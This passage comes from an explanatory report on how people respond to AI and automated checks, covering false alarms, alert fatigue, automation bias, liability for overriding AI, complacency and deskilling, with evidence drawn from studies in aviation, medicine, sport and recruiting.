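Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they also agreed with 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm, probably because they looked at the gauge first.

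Their tracking suffered too, even before any alarm sounded in a trial. This suggests they were watching the gauge when they could have left it to the alarm, which never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, contrary to Meyer's reasoning, while misses reduced only reliance.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because they are easier to notice. A person often recognises a false alarm at once but may learn of a miss only later, if at all. This difference can be larger with an AI check. A doctor has to deal with every false alarm but may never hear about the patients the AI should have flagged.

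The evidence on whether false alarms reduce reliance is mixed. Dixon's groups had only about eight students each. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of the effect in four larger experiments, although they didn't design those experiments to detect it. But they list a later experiment, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among those that found false alarms affecting both reliance and compliance.

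When people have time to check, misses can quickly make them stop trusting all-clears. In Manzey's second experiment, students almost never checked an all-clear when 98% of all-clears were right. When 93% were right, they checked about 40% of them. When students also had an extra task, the same drop raised the share to only about 9%.

### Controllers who kept responding

Experienced professionals can tolerate many false alarms without neglecting the true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

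Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts neglected more of the true ones or responded more slowly. More neglect would be expected if controllers discounted all alerts equally. These centres did have more unanswered alerts, but apparently because there were more false alerts to ignore. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the conference version of the study, adds that aircraft at these centres were no more likely to come too close to each other.

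The likely explanation is that controllers don't depend on the alert to know what is happening. They watch the aircraft continuously and had often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared. They can also see when an alert is false. A person whose decisions an AI checks likewise forms a view of the case before any flag appears, which is a reason to expect them to tell true flags from false ones better than students whose only information is an alarm.

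An alert that confirms what a controller already knows adds little, so alerts are most useful for conflicts that controllers find hard to visualise. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the system for these conflicts but complied with it less. Controllers therefore seem to have been less willing to act on the alerts they needed most.

The result also comes from alerts that were right more than half the time, and many alerts are right less often than that. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route centres were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified as false 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace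 over 11 months. Controllers who respond well when half of alerts are true might not when fewer than one in a hundred is.

### Drug alerts and repeated reminders

Doctors have overridden drug alerts in large numbers for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

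High override rates are weak evidence of fatigue. If 16% of flags are right, a doctor who judges every flag correctly will override 84% of them. The important measure is how many of the overrides are wrong. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. At the high end, doctors were ignoring only bad alerts, but at the low end they were also dismissing many good ones.

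Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

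Two other explanations had little support. Clinicians with more patients and visits were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of a newly introduced reminder didn't decline over time, as it should have if exposure alone dulled attention. The effect of repeats fits reasoned discounting better, because a clinician who has already rejected a reminder for a good reason learns nothing from seeing it again. The effect of several reminders in one visit could reflect either discounting or lack of time. These are correlations, and monthly or yearly patient counts may not show how busy a clinician was on a particular afternoon.

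The updating model is another possible explanation for why doctors in Taichung accepted fewer of MedGuard's alerts over time. Under this model, acceptance would level off, as it did there, at the share of alerts that doctors thought worth acting on. But learning would produce a similar curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Attention and security warnings

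The best evidence that repetition alone reduces attention comes from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings each day of a five-day working week. Attention declined as the warnings recurred, then partly recovered overnight. People who had decided the warnings were unreliable would still think so the next day, so that decision wouldn't explain the recovery.

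Changing the warnings' appearance also slowed the decline substantially. This too suggests that the decline comes from waning attention, since a new appearance gives people no reason to think a warning is more accurate. In a separate three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, and the decline was again smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

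This seems to conflict with Ancker's finding that acceptance of new reminders held steady. The results may differ because the tasks do. A phone user can dismiss a permission warning without understanding it, whereas a clinical reminder concerns a particular patient and often contains something the clinician needs to know. An AI check could resemble either. Doctors might learn to ignore a box with the same heading and the same two buttons every time, as phone users ignore permission warnings, but a flag that explains what is wrong with a particular prescription gives them something new to read.

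### SHAKED: an accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

In 2026 a hospital trial showed that even an accurate AI can lose most of its users within weeks. SHAKED is a decision-support system for emergency departments, built on several large language models. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), it analyses patients' data at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and picks out complex or unusual cases. Its developers told the outlet that it had cut admission time by an hour.

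*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the AI tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

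The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall fall in use to this fatigue within shifts. The hourly figure suggests that tiredness or lack of time mattered, but it can't by itself explain why use fell over four weeks. Doctors still started each shift fresh in the fourth week, so unless they were working longer hours or seeing the tool later in the day, something else must have changed. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases the tool could help with. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors were choosing when to use it.

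The accuracy figure also doesn't rule out that doctors have good reason to discount the tool. An output can be clinically appropriate and still contain nothing new to an experienced doctor. In the updating model, people judge a tool by whether its last few outputs seemed worth the time, so a doctor might reasonably stop opening one that is nearly always right about things the doctor already knows. An AI check avoids some of this problem by flagging only the decisions it disagrees with.

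The trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, not whether they heeded an objection to a decision. Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so its output couldn't influence them when they were too busy to do so. An automatic flag would reach a doctor eight hours into a shift without being requested, but it would also interrupt the doctor, who might close it without reading it. The trial gives good reason to worry that this would happen more often late in a shift, but it didn't measure how often. Finding out would require recording the hour of each override and having someone else judge later whether the flag was right.

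## Why people give way to flags that are wrong

While some doctors ignore correct flags, others abandon right decisions because of false ones. This second error, called automation bias, is why the check harmed the deferential user in the earlier example.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

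In 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions, and each time a gauge or the map on the same screen contradicted it. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, they guessed that the aid was right 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they didn't follow it because they overrated it. Students who followed more of the wrong instructions were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

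Professional pilots made the same mistake in a more realistic simulation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine when the alerting system falsely reported a fire, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

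People can follow a machine when it is wrong because they don't look at the evidence against it, or because they look and give way anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. If an AI wrongly flags a prescription, a doctor who changes it without looking at the case again shows the weak form. The bias is strong if the doctor looks again, still sees good reasons for the prescription, and changes it anyway.

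Telling people to check the evidence may not stop them from following wrong flags. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka's team found that neither telling students to verify everything the aid announced nor adding the word "Verify" to each message made a clear difference. A second crew member didn't help either. Teaching students about automation bias did help, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

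### When clinicians answer first

In these experiments, the machine gave its instruction before people had committed to an answer. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes an experiment closer to an AI check. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw the output of a fictitious AI and then answered again. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' average confidence still rose by 5.7 points.

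Expertise seems to give people only partial protection against wrong flags. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions.

Other experiments suggest that clinicians are more often too stubborn than too deferential. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images. They recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In most of the experiments, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

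When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians switched to its answer in 28% of cases. They were about five times as likely to keep a right answer as to switch to a wrong one, and about twice as likely to keep a wrong answer as to correct it. The rate of switching varied widely between experiments. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans switched in 13% of disagreements, while seven orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures switched in 44%.

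The general practitioners may have deferred more because skin lesions were outside their speciality, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Automation bias is a danger, but it may not always be the main one. In a hospital whose specialists rarely change their minds, ignoring correct flags could do more harm than accepting false ones.

Clinicians' rate of agreement with an AI is a poor measure of how much it sways them. In Cabitza's experiments, the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer in 27% of cases, so a clinician who never changed an answer would still agree with it 73% of the time. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures influence, defined as the AI's capacity to change a person's mind or their confidence in a decision. It analyses more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, probably including many from Cabitza's experiments.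 Final answers matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied greatly. For the knee scans, the odds of wrongly keeping an answer were about seven times the odds of rightly changing it.

To measure automation bias, a hospital needs to record the doctor's first decision, the AI's response and the final decision, and then find out which was right. Those three records are easy to collect under an AI check because the doctor decides before any flag appears.

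### Blame for overriding the AI

In those experiments nobody could sue the clinicians. In a real hospital, a doctor who overrides a flag may have to defend that choice in court, which gives doctors a reason to accept flags they doubt.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how much an AI's opinion affects blame in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes. They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Different jurors heard different things about the AI:

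| What jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in every version of the case. When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI, the share of jurors who sided with the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower than when there was no AI. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms eliminated this drop. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

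The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because if an AI found the bleed, a careful radiologist could perhaps have found it too. But the cases that reach court are a misleading sample of overrides. A doctor might reject a hundred false alarms and one correct flag, and only the last rejection would lead to a lawsuit. Jurors who don't know how many false alarms the AI raises can't tell whether the doctor had good reason to doubt it.

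In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A small calculation shows how this can lead a doctor to accept flags that are bad for patients. Suppose, as before, that correcting an error gains a patient one point and spoiling a right decision loses one. A doctor who thinks only of patients, and can't tell which flags are right, should accept a flag only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

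Now suppose that overriding a correct flag also exposes the doctor to five points of legal risk and worry, while accepting a false alarm exposes the doctor to none. The doctor then does better by accepting any flag with more than a one-in-seven chance of being right. Flags from the earlier AI are all above that threshold, since 16% of them are right. But accepting them all would correct 180 errors and replace 980 right decisions with wrong ones.

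Teaching doctors about automation bias wouldn't solve this problem, because the doctor in the example has judged the flag correctly and is responding to the risk of blame. Changing how doctors review cases might help. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, presented 282 mock jurors with the same brain bleed, again flagged by AI. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

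The experiment can't show whether jurors gave credit for the second look or for the independent first one. An AI check already includes the first reading, so its users may face less blame if they look again after a flag and can prove it. But this takes time, and a doctor with a full waiting room may find it quicker to accept the flag.

Real trials could also turn out differently, since lawyers would argue about the AI and jurors would discuss the case together. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents address how AI changes a doctor's liability. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. Protecting doctors from blame for following a bad flag wouldn't remove the penalty for overriding a good one, and might give them another reason to defer to the AI.

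A machine's recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* cites a 2026 study by Albright in which recommendations for lenient bail affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. A judge who follows such a recommendation can point to it if something goes wrong. But concern about reputation can also make people reject recommendations. The same paper cites experiments in which people disregarded an AI's recommendations because they cared how they looked to others.

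### Umpires and public reversals

The prospect of a public reversal also affects decisions. After Hawk-Eye reviews began in tennis, the share of balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line that umpires wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points. The share landing up to 20 millimetres inside the line that they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

David Almog and his co-authors think the reason is that one kind of reversal causes more trouble than the other. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was actually out, this usually settles who won the point. If it shows that a ball called out was actually in, the call has already stopped the rally, and the chair umpire must decide, in front of the players and the crowd, whether to award the point or replay it.

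Reviews corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 millimetres of the line, compared with 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Umpires still moved towards mistaken "in" calls, which were easier to put right, so they don't seem to have been trying simply to minimise reversals.

After a reversal within a match, umpires' close calls also shifted away from the mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call. These comparisons are only suggestive, because players chose which calls to challenge. The comparison with earlier years has a similar weakness, since tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and his co-authors compared only tournaments that had matches both with and without reviews, the shift from earlier years was still sizeable, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

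Baseball umpires' reactions to individual reversals seem to fade quickly. Major League Baseball introduced automated reviews of ball and strike calls in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* found that umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone where the system had overruled them, but the adjustments didn't consistently last into the next game. Umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's strike zone over the season, but the league had changed its definition of the zone at the same time.

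An AI check can't overrule anyone, but its flags can still be unpleasant, especially if a supervisor sees them or the doctor has to justify each override in writing. Doctors might therefore avoid decisions that are often flagged. MedGuard, for example, examines only the drugs a doctor prescribes, so a doctor could avoid an alert by leaving out an unusual drug that the patient needs. The record would show a prescription without a flag, and nobody would count the omission as automation bias.

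### Why experience may not correct misplaced trust

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn that an AI was wrong if they saw the outcome immediately after each decision. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as much less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups.

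In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians still rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others, when both ratings should have been zero.

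The physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At the rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A physician who compared the two groups would think the AI had been right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but physicians left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

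The AI's label came before the decision, so these experiments don't show how readily a doctor abandons an answer they have already reached. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. The physicians' ratings of the drug after 60 patients are harder to defend.

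Real doctors often have even less to learn from, because their decision determines whether they see an outcome. A biopsy can reveal whether a patient has cancer, but if the doctor decides against one, there is no result. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of such decisions and finds out whether the machine was right only if they choose to act.

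De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a person may never find out whether the machine is better. In some situations, the person hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. In others, the person may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. Seeing more cases doesn't necessarily help, because the person's choices filter what they see.

Whether people find out that a flag was wrong depends on what happens after they accept it. In breast screening, accepting a flag can lead to further tests, which show whether the AI was right. With prescriptions, accepting a flag often means withdrawing the drug, so nobody sees what it would have done.

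Suppose that a wrong prescription visibly harms one patient in ten, that a right one harms nobody, and that the AI raises the same 1,160 flags a year, of which 180 are right. A doctor who overrides every flag sees 18 patients harmed, so the flags seem to be right 1.6% of the time, a tenth of the true rate. A doctor who accepts every flag sees no patients harmed by the withdrawn drugs, and would see the same if all 1,160 flags were false. Unless some of the 980 patients who lost the right drug become noticeably worse, this doctor has no reason to doubt the check. Over years of working with the same AI, the first doctor could come to trust it less and the second to trust it more.

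### When giving way is right

Giving way is a good policy if the AI is accurate enough. In Skitka's study, students with an aid followed most of its wrong instructions, but they still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid helped them on the 88 events where it was right.

When a decision has two possible answers and the person and the AI agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the AI is more accurate, it is right in more than half of those cases. A person who can't tell true flags from false ones should then accept them all, provided that missing an error is as bad as changing a right decision to a wrong one. If the AI is less accurate, the person should reject them all.

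The doctor in the earlier example is right 98% of the time, so deferring to the first AI, which judges 90% of prescriptions correctly, increases errors. Deferring to the better AI reduces them, because it judges 98.8% of prescriptions correctly and its flags are right 65% of the time.

But a doctor who accepts every flag makes exactly the same decisions as the AI and adds nothing to its accuracy. The doctor's contribution comes from rejecting the right flags. The table shows what different doctors would achieve with the better AI:

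| Doctor's response to flags | Errors left per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 200 |
| Accepts half at random | 159 |
| Accepts all of them | 118 |
| Accepts 90% of true flags and 30% of false alarms | 67 |

Overriding some flags at random is worse than accepting them all. For overrides to help, the doctor must be at least 1.8 times as likely to reject a false alarm as a true flag. If 95% of flags were right, the doctor would have to be at least 19 times as likely. So as an AI improves, people must get better at telling false alarms from true flags for their overrides to help, and at some point most people may do better by accepting every flag.

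Clinicians can sometimes tell good AI advice from bad. In two of the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues analysed, the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, yet its advice made clinicians more accurate. Deferring every time would have made them less accurate. In the spinal X-ray experiment, accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, but only seven specialists took part, and they read 12 images each.

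The best reason to override a more accurate AI is having information it lacks. Tennis umpires rarely have any, because the call depends only on where the ball landed, which Hawk-Eye measures to within a few millimetres on average. A doctor, however, may know that a patient has taken the flagged drug safely for years at another hospital, which isn't in the record. If the doctor's reason is already in the record, it is a weaker reason to override, because the AI may have taken it into account.

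An AI's overall accuracy can also hide weaknesses with particular kinds of patients. A doctor who always defers won't catch these weaknesses or notice if a software update or a change in the patients makes the AI worse. For the doctor in this example, the check would start to do harm once fewer than half of its flags were right. The override rate would stay at zero throughout, so the hospital couldn't use it to detect the problem.

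## How the check changes a person's own care and skill

A complacent doctor assumes a decision is right when the AI doesn't flag it, and stops rechecking difficult cases. Over months, by working less carefully, the doctor could also get less practice and become worse at the task, even when trying hard.

### How much carelessness a check can absorb

If people heed every correct flag, an error gets through only when the person makes it and the AI stays silent:

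chance that an error gets through = e × m.

As before, e is the person's error rate. The new letter, m, is the chance that the AI stays silent when the person has made an error.

Suppose a person gets 10% of decisions wrong and the AI misses 20% of those errors, the worst rate in MedGuard's early tests. The check cuts the errors that get through from 10 per 100 decisions to 2. If the person then becomes less careful and gets 25% of decisions wrong, 5 errors get through, which is still half as many as without the check. The benefit disappears only when the person gets 50% wrong, because the AI then misses 10 errors per 100 decisions, as many as the person made before the check.

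The break-even point is the original error rate divided by m, the share of the person's errors that the AI misses, so it is much lower when the person and the AI fail on the same cases. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of two inspectors who each find 70% of faulty components. Together they should find 91%, but only if they work completely independently, which people rarely do. An AI can also miss the same cases as a person, since a faint tumour is hard for both to see. If the AI misses 60% of the person's errors, the break-even point falls from 50% to about 17%.

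| Person's errors per 100 decisions | Get through if the AI misses 20% | Get through if the AI misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 16.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 |

Ignoring correct flags has the same effect as a weaker AI. If the AI catches 80% of errors but the person acts on only half of its correct flags, 60% of errors still get through, and the break-even point is again about 17%. A hospital whose doctors have alert fatigue can therefore tolerate much less complacency.

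The last column may be too pessimistic, because careless errors are often simple slips that an AI catches easily. Suppose the original 10 errors are hard ones, of which the AI misses 60%, and carelessness adds 15 slips, of which it misses 20%. Then 6 hard errors and 3 slips get through, for a total of 9, compared with 10 without the check.

People who relax when an AI checks their work may be responding sensibly. Suppose a doctor makes 25 errors in every 100 decisions when relaxed and 20 when taking extra care. Without a check, the extra care keeps five errors from reaching patients. With an AI that catches 80% of errors, it keeps only one from reaching them, because the AI would have caught the other four. A busy doctor could reasonably spend the time on something else. But when the system is down, all 25 of the relaxed doctor's errors reach patients.

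### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model based on similar reasoning. In the model, a person can spend effort to examine a case properly, and does so only when the machine's advice leaves enough doubt. A more accurate machine leaves less doubt, so the person examines fewer cases, and the two together can become less accurate even though the machine has improved.

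To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The profiles came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. These recruiters were told the AI's accuracy in their instructions. The table shows the results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

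| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Almost 100% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and Dell'Acqua describes them as falling asleep at the wheel. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the better AI didn't clearly make them try less than they would have alone. The recruiters with the 75% AI were the unusual group, spending ten seconds longer.

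The difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups was small enough to be chance. The worse AI's advantage was clearer, though still borderline, on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence. Retellings have exaggerated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. In the experiment they did slightly better, though this difference could also be chance.

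Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI followed about 74% of its recommendations and would have done far better by following all of them, so they didn't lose accuracy by deferring too much overall. The experiment is good evidence that people work harder when they know an AI is mediocre. It is weaker evidence about an AI check, because the recruiters saw the AI's advice before they decided and the task took only about an hour.

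### Looking without noticing

Time spent can be a poor measure of care. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects.

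The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. But both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took about the same time and reported trying equally hard.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. These students may also have lacked practice. By the last 80 images, students working alone had spent about an hour finding defects, while those with the robot had seen every defect already marked. Either way, a hospital that recorded only how long doctors spent on each case could miss the change.

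The order of work also matters. These students worked after the robot, but under an AI check the person works first. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which pairs of people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other. The person who came second and saw a reliable partner's decisions checked much less. As the researchers had predicted, the person who came first didn't slacken, because someone else would see their decisions. In Cymek's own experiment, which simulated mammogram reading, second inspectors who saw their partner's marks also searched for less time than first inspectors.

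This is encouraging for AI checks, since a doctor whose work an AI reviews is in the first inspector's position. But the reviewers in these experiments were people, and doctors may care less about a machine's assessment of their work. Doctors also see the AI catch slips month after month, which could make relaxing more tempting than in a short experiment.

### Cancers without a mark

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain signs of cancer, and research shows what can happen when professionals take the absence of a mark as reassurance. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 professional readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. Another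 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the software's marks.

| Where the software put its marks | Cancers | Right decisions without marks | Right decisions with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Nowhere | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Readers who used the software were less than half as likely as those without it to recall a woman for further tests when it hadn't marked her cancer. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Leaving them out raises the figures for completely unmarked cancers to 54% without the software and 33% with it, so a gap remains.

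Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, which would be complacency. Or they may have searched carefully enough and noticed something suspicious, but given too much weight to the absence of a mark and decided it was harmless. Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the software, so reading first didn't fully protect them. However, they didn't have to record a decision before seeing the marks, which an AI check would require.

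The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap was 25 percentage points for completely unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. These readers had also used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed only about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds.

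Readers working without the software tended to miss the same cancers that it did. They missed 10% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 43% of the others. If they had the same error rates in the earlier trial, then of every 100 cancers they would miss 7 of the 70 that the software marked and 13 of the 30 that it didn't. The software would therefore fail to mark about 65% of the cancers that readers missed, compared with 30% of all cancers. An AI can thus catch a much smaller share of a person's errors than its overall sensitivity suggests.

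In that earlier trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the software, and on average the software neither helped nor harmed them. An average effect of zero can mean the software changed nothing, or that it helped with some cancers and led readers to overlook others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the results because common assessment methods may miss cases where a computer makes decisions worse.

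### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Losing skill is different from losing care. Complacent doctors should become more careful as soon as they know the AI is off, but doctors who have lost skill will still do worse. Wang and Baiocchi would call this loss of skill a negative skilling effect.

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before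 the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower after the AI arrived.

Complacency doesn't explain this well, because the doctors could see whether the AI was on and had no reason to expect its help when it was off. They may have lost skill, or they may have kept a habit of waiting for the AI's marks. In correspondence printed with the letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov favour habit as the explanation. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less far over the bowel wall when they had AI.

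van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when an AI reliably takes over part of a task. For example, they might spend less time scanning each frame for growths and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could improve examinations with AI while making doctors worse at finding growths without it, so it becomes dangerous mainly when the AI is absent or wrong.

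The Polish study can't show that AI caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the two periods fell in different seasons. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often men. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed. In their reply to the letters, three of the researchers wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

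If the decline is real, other trials may also overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. That difference may be partly due to doctors becoming used to AI and doing worse without it in the comparison examinations. If unaided detection had fallen by six points in those trials too, the fall would account for about three-quarters of the apparent benefit.

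### The 2026 evidence from Norway

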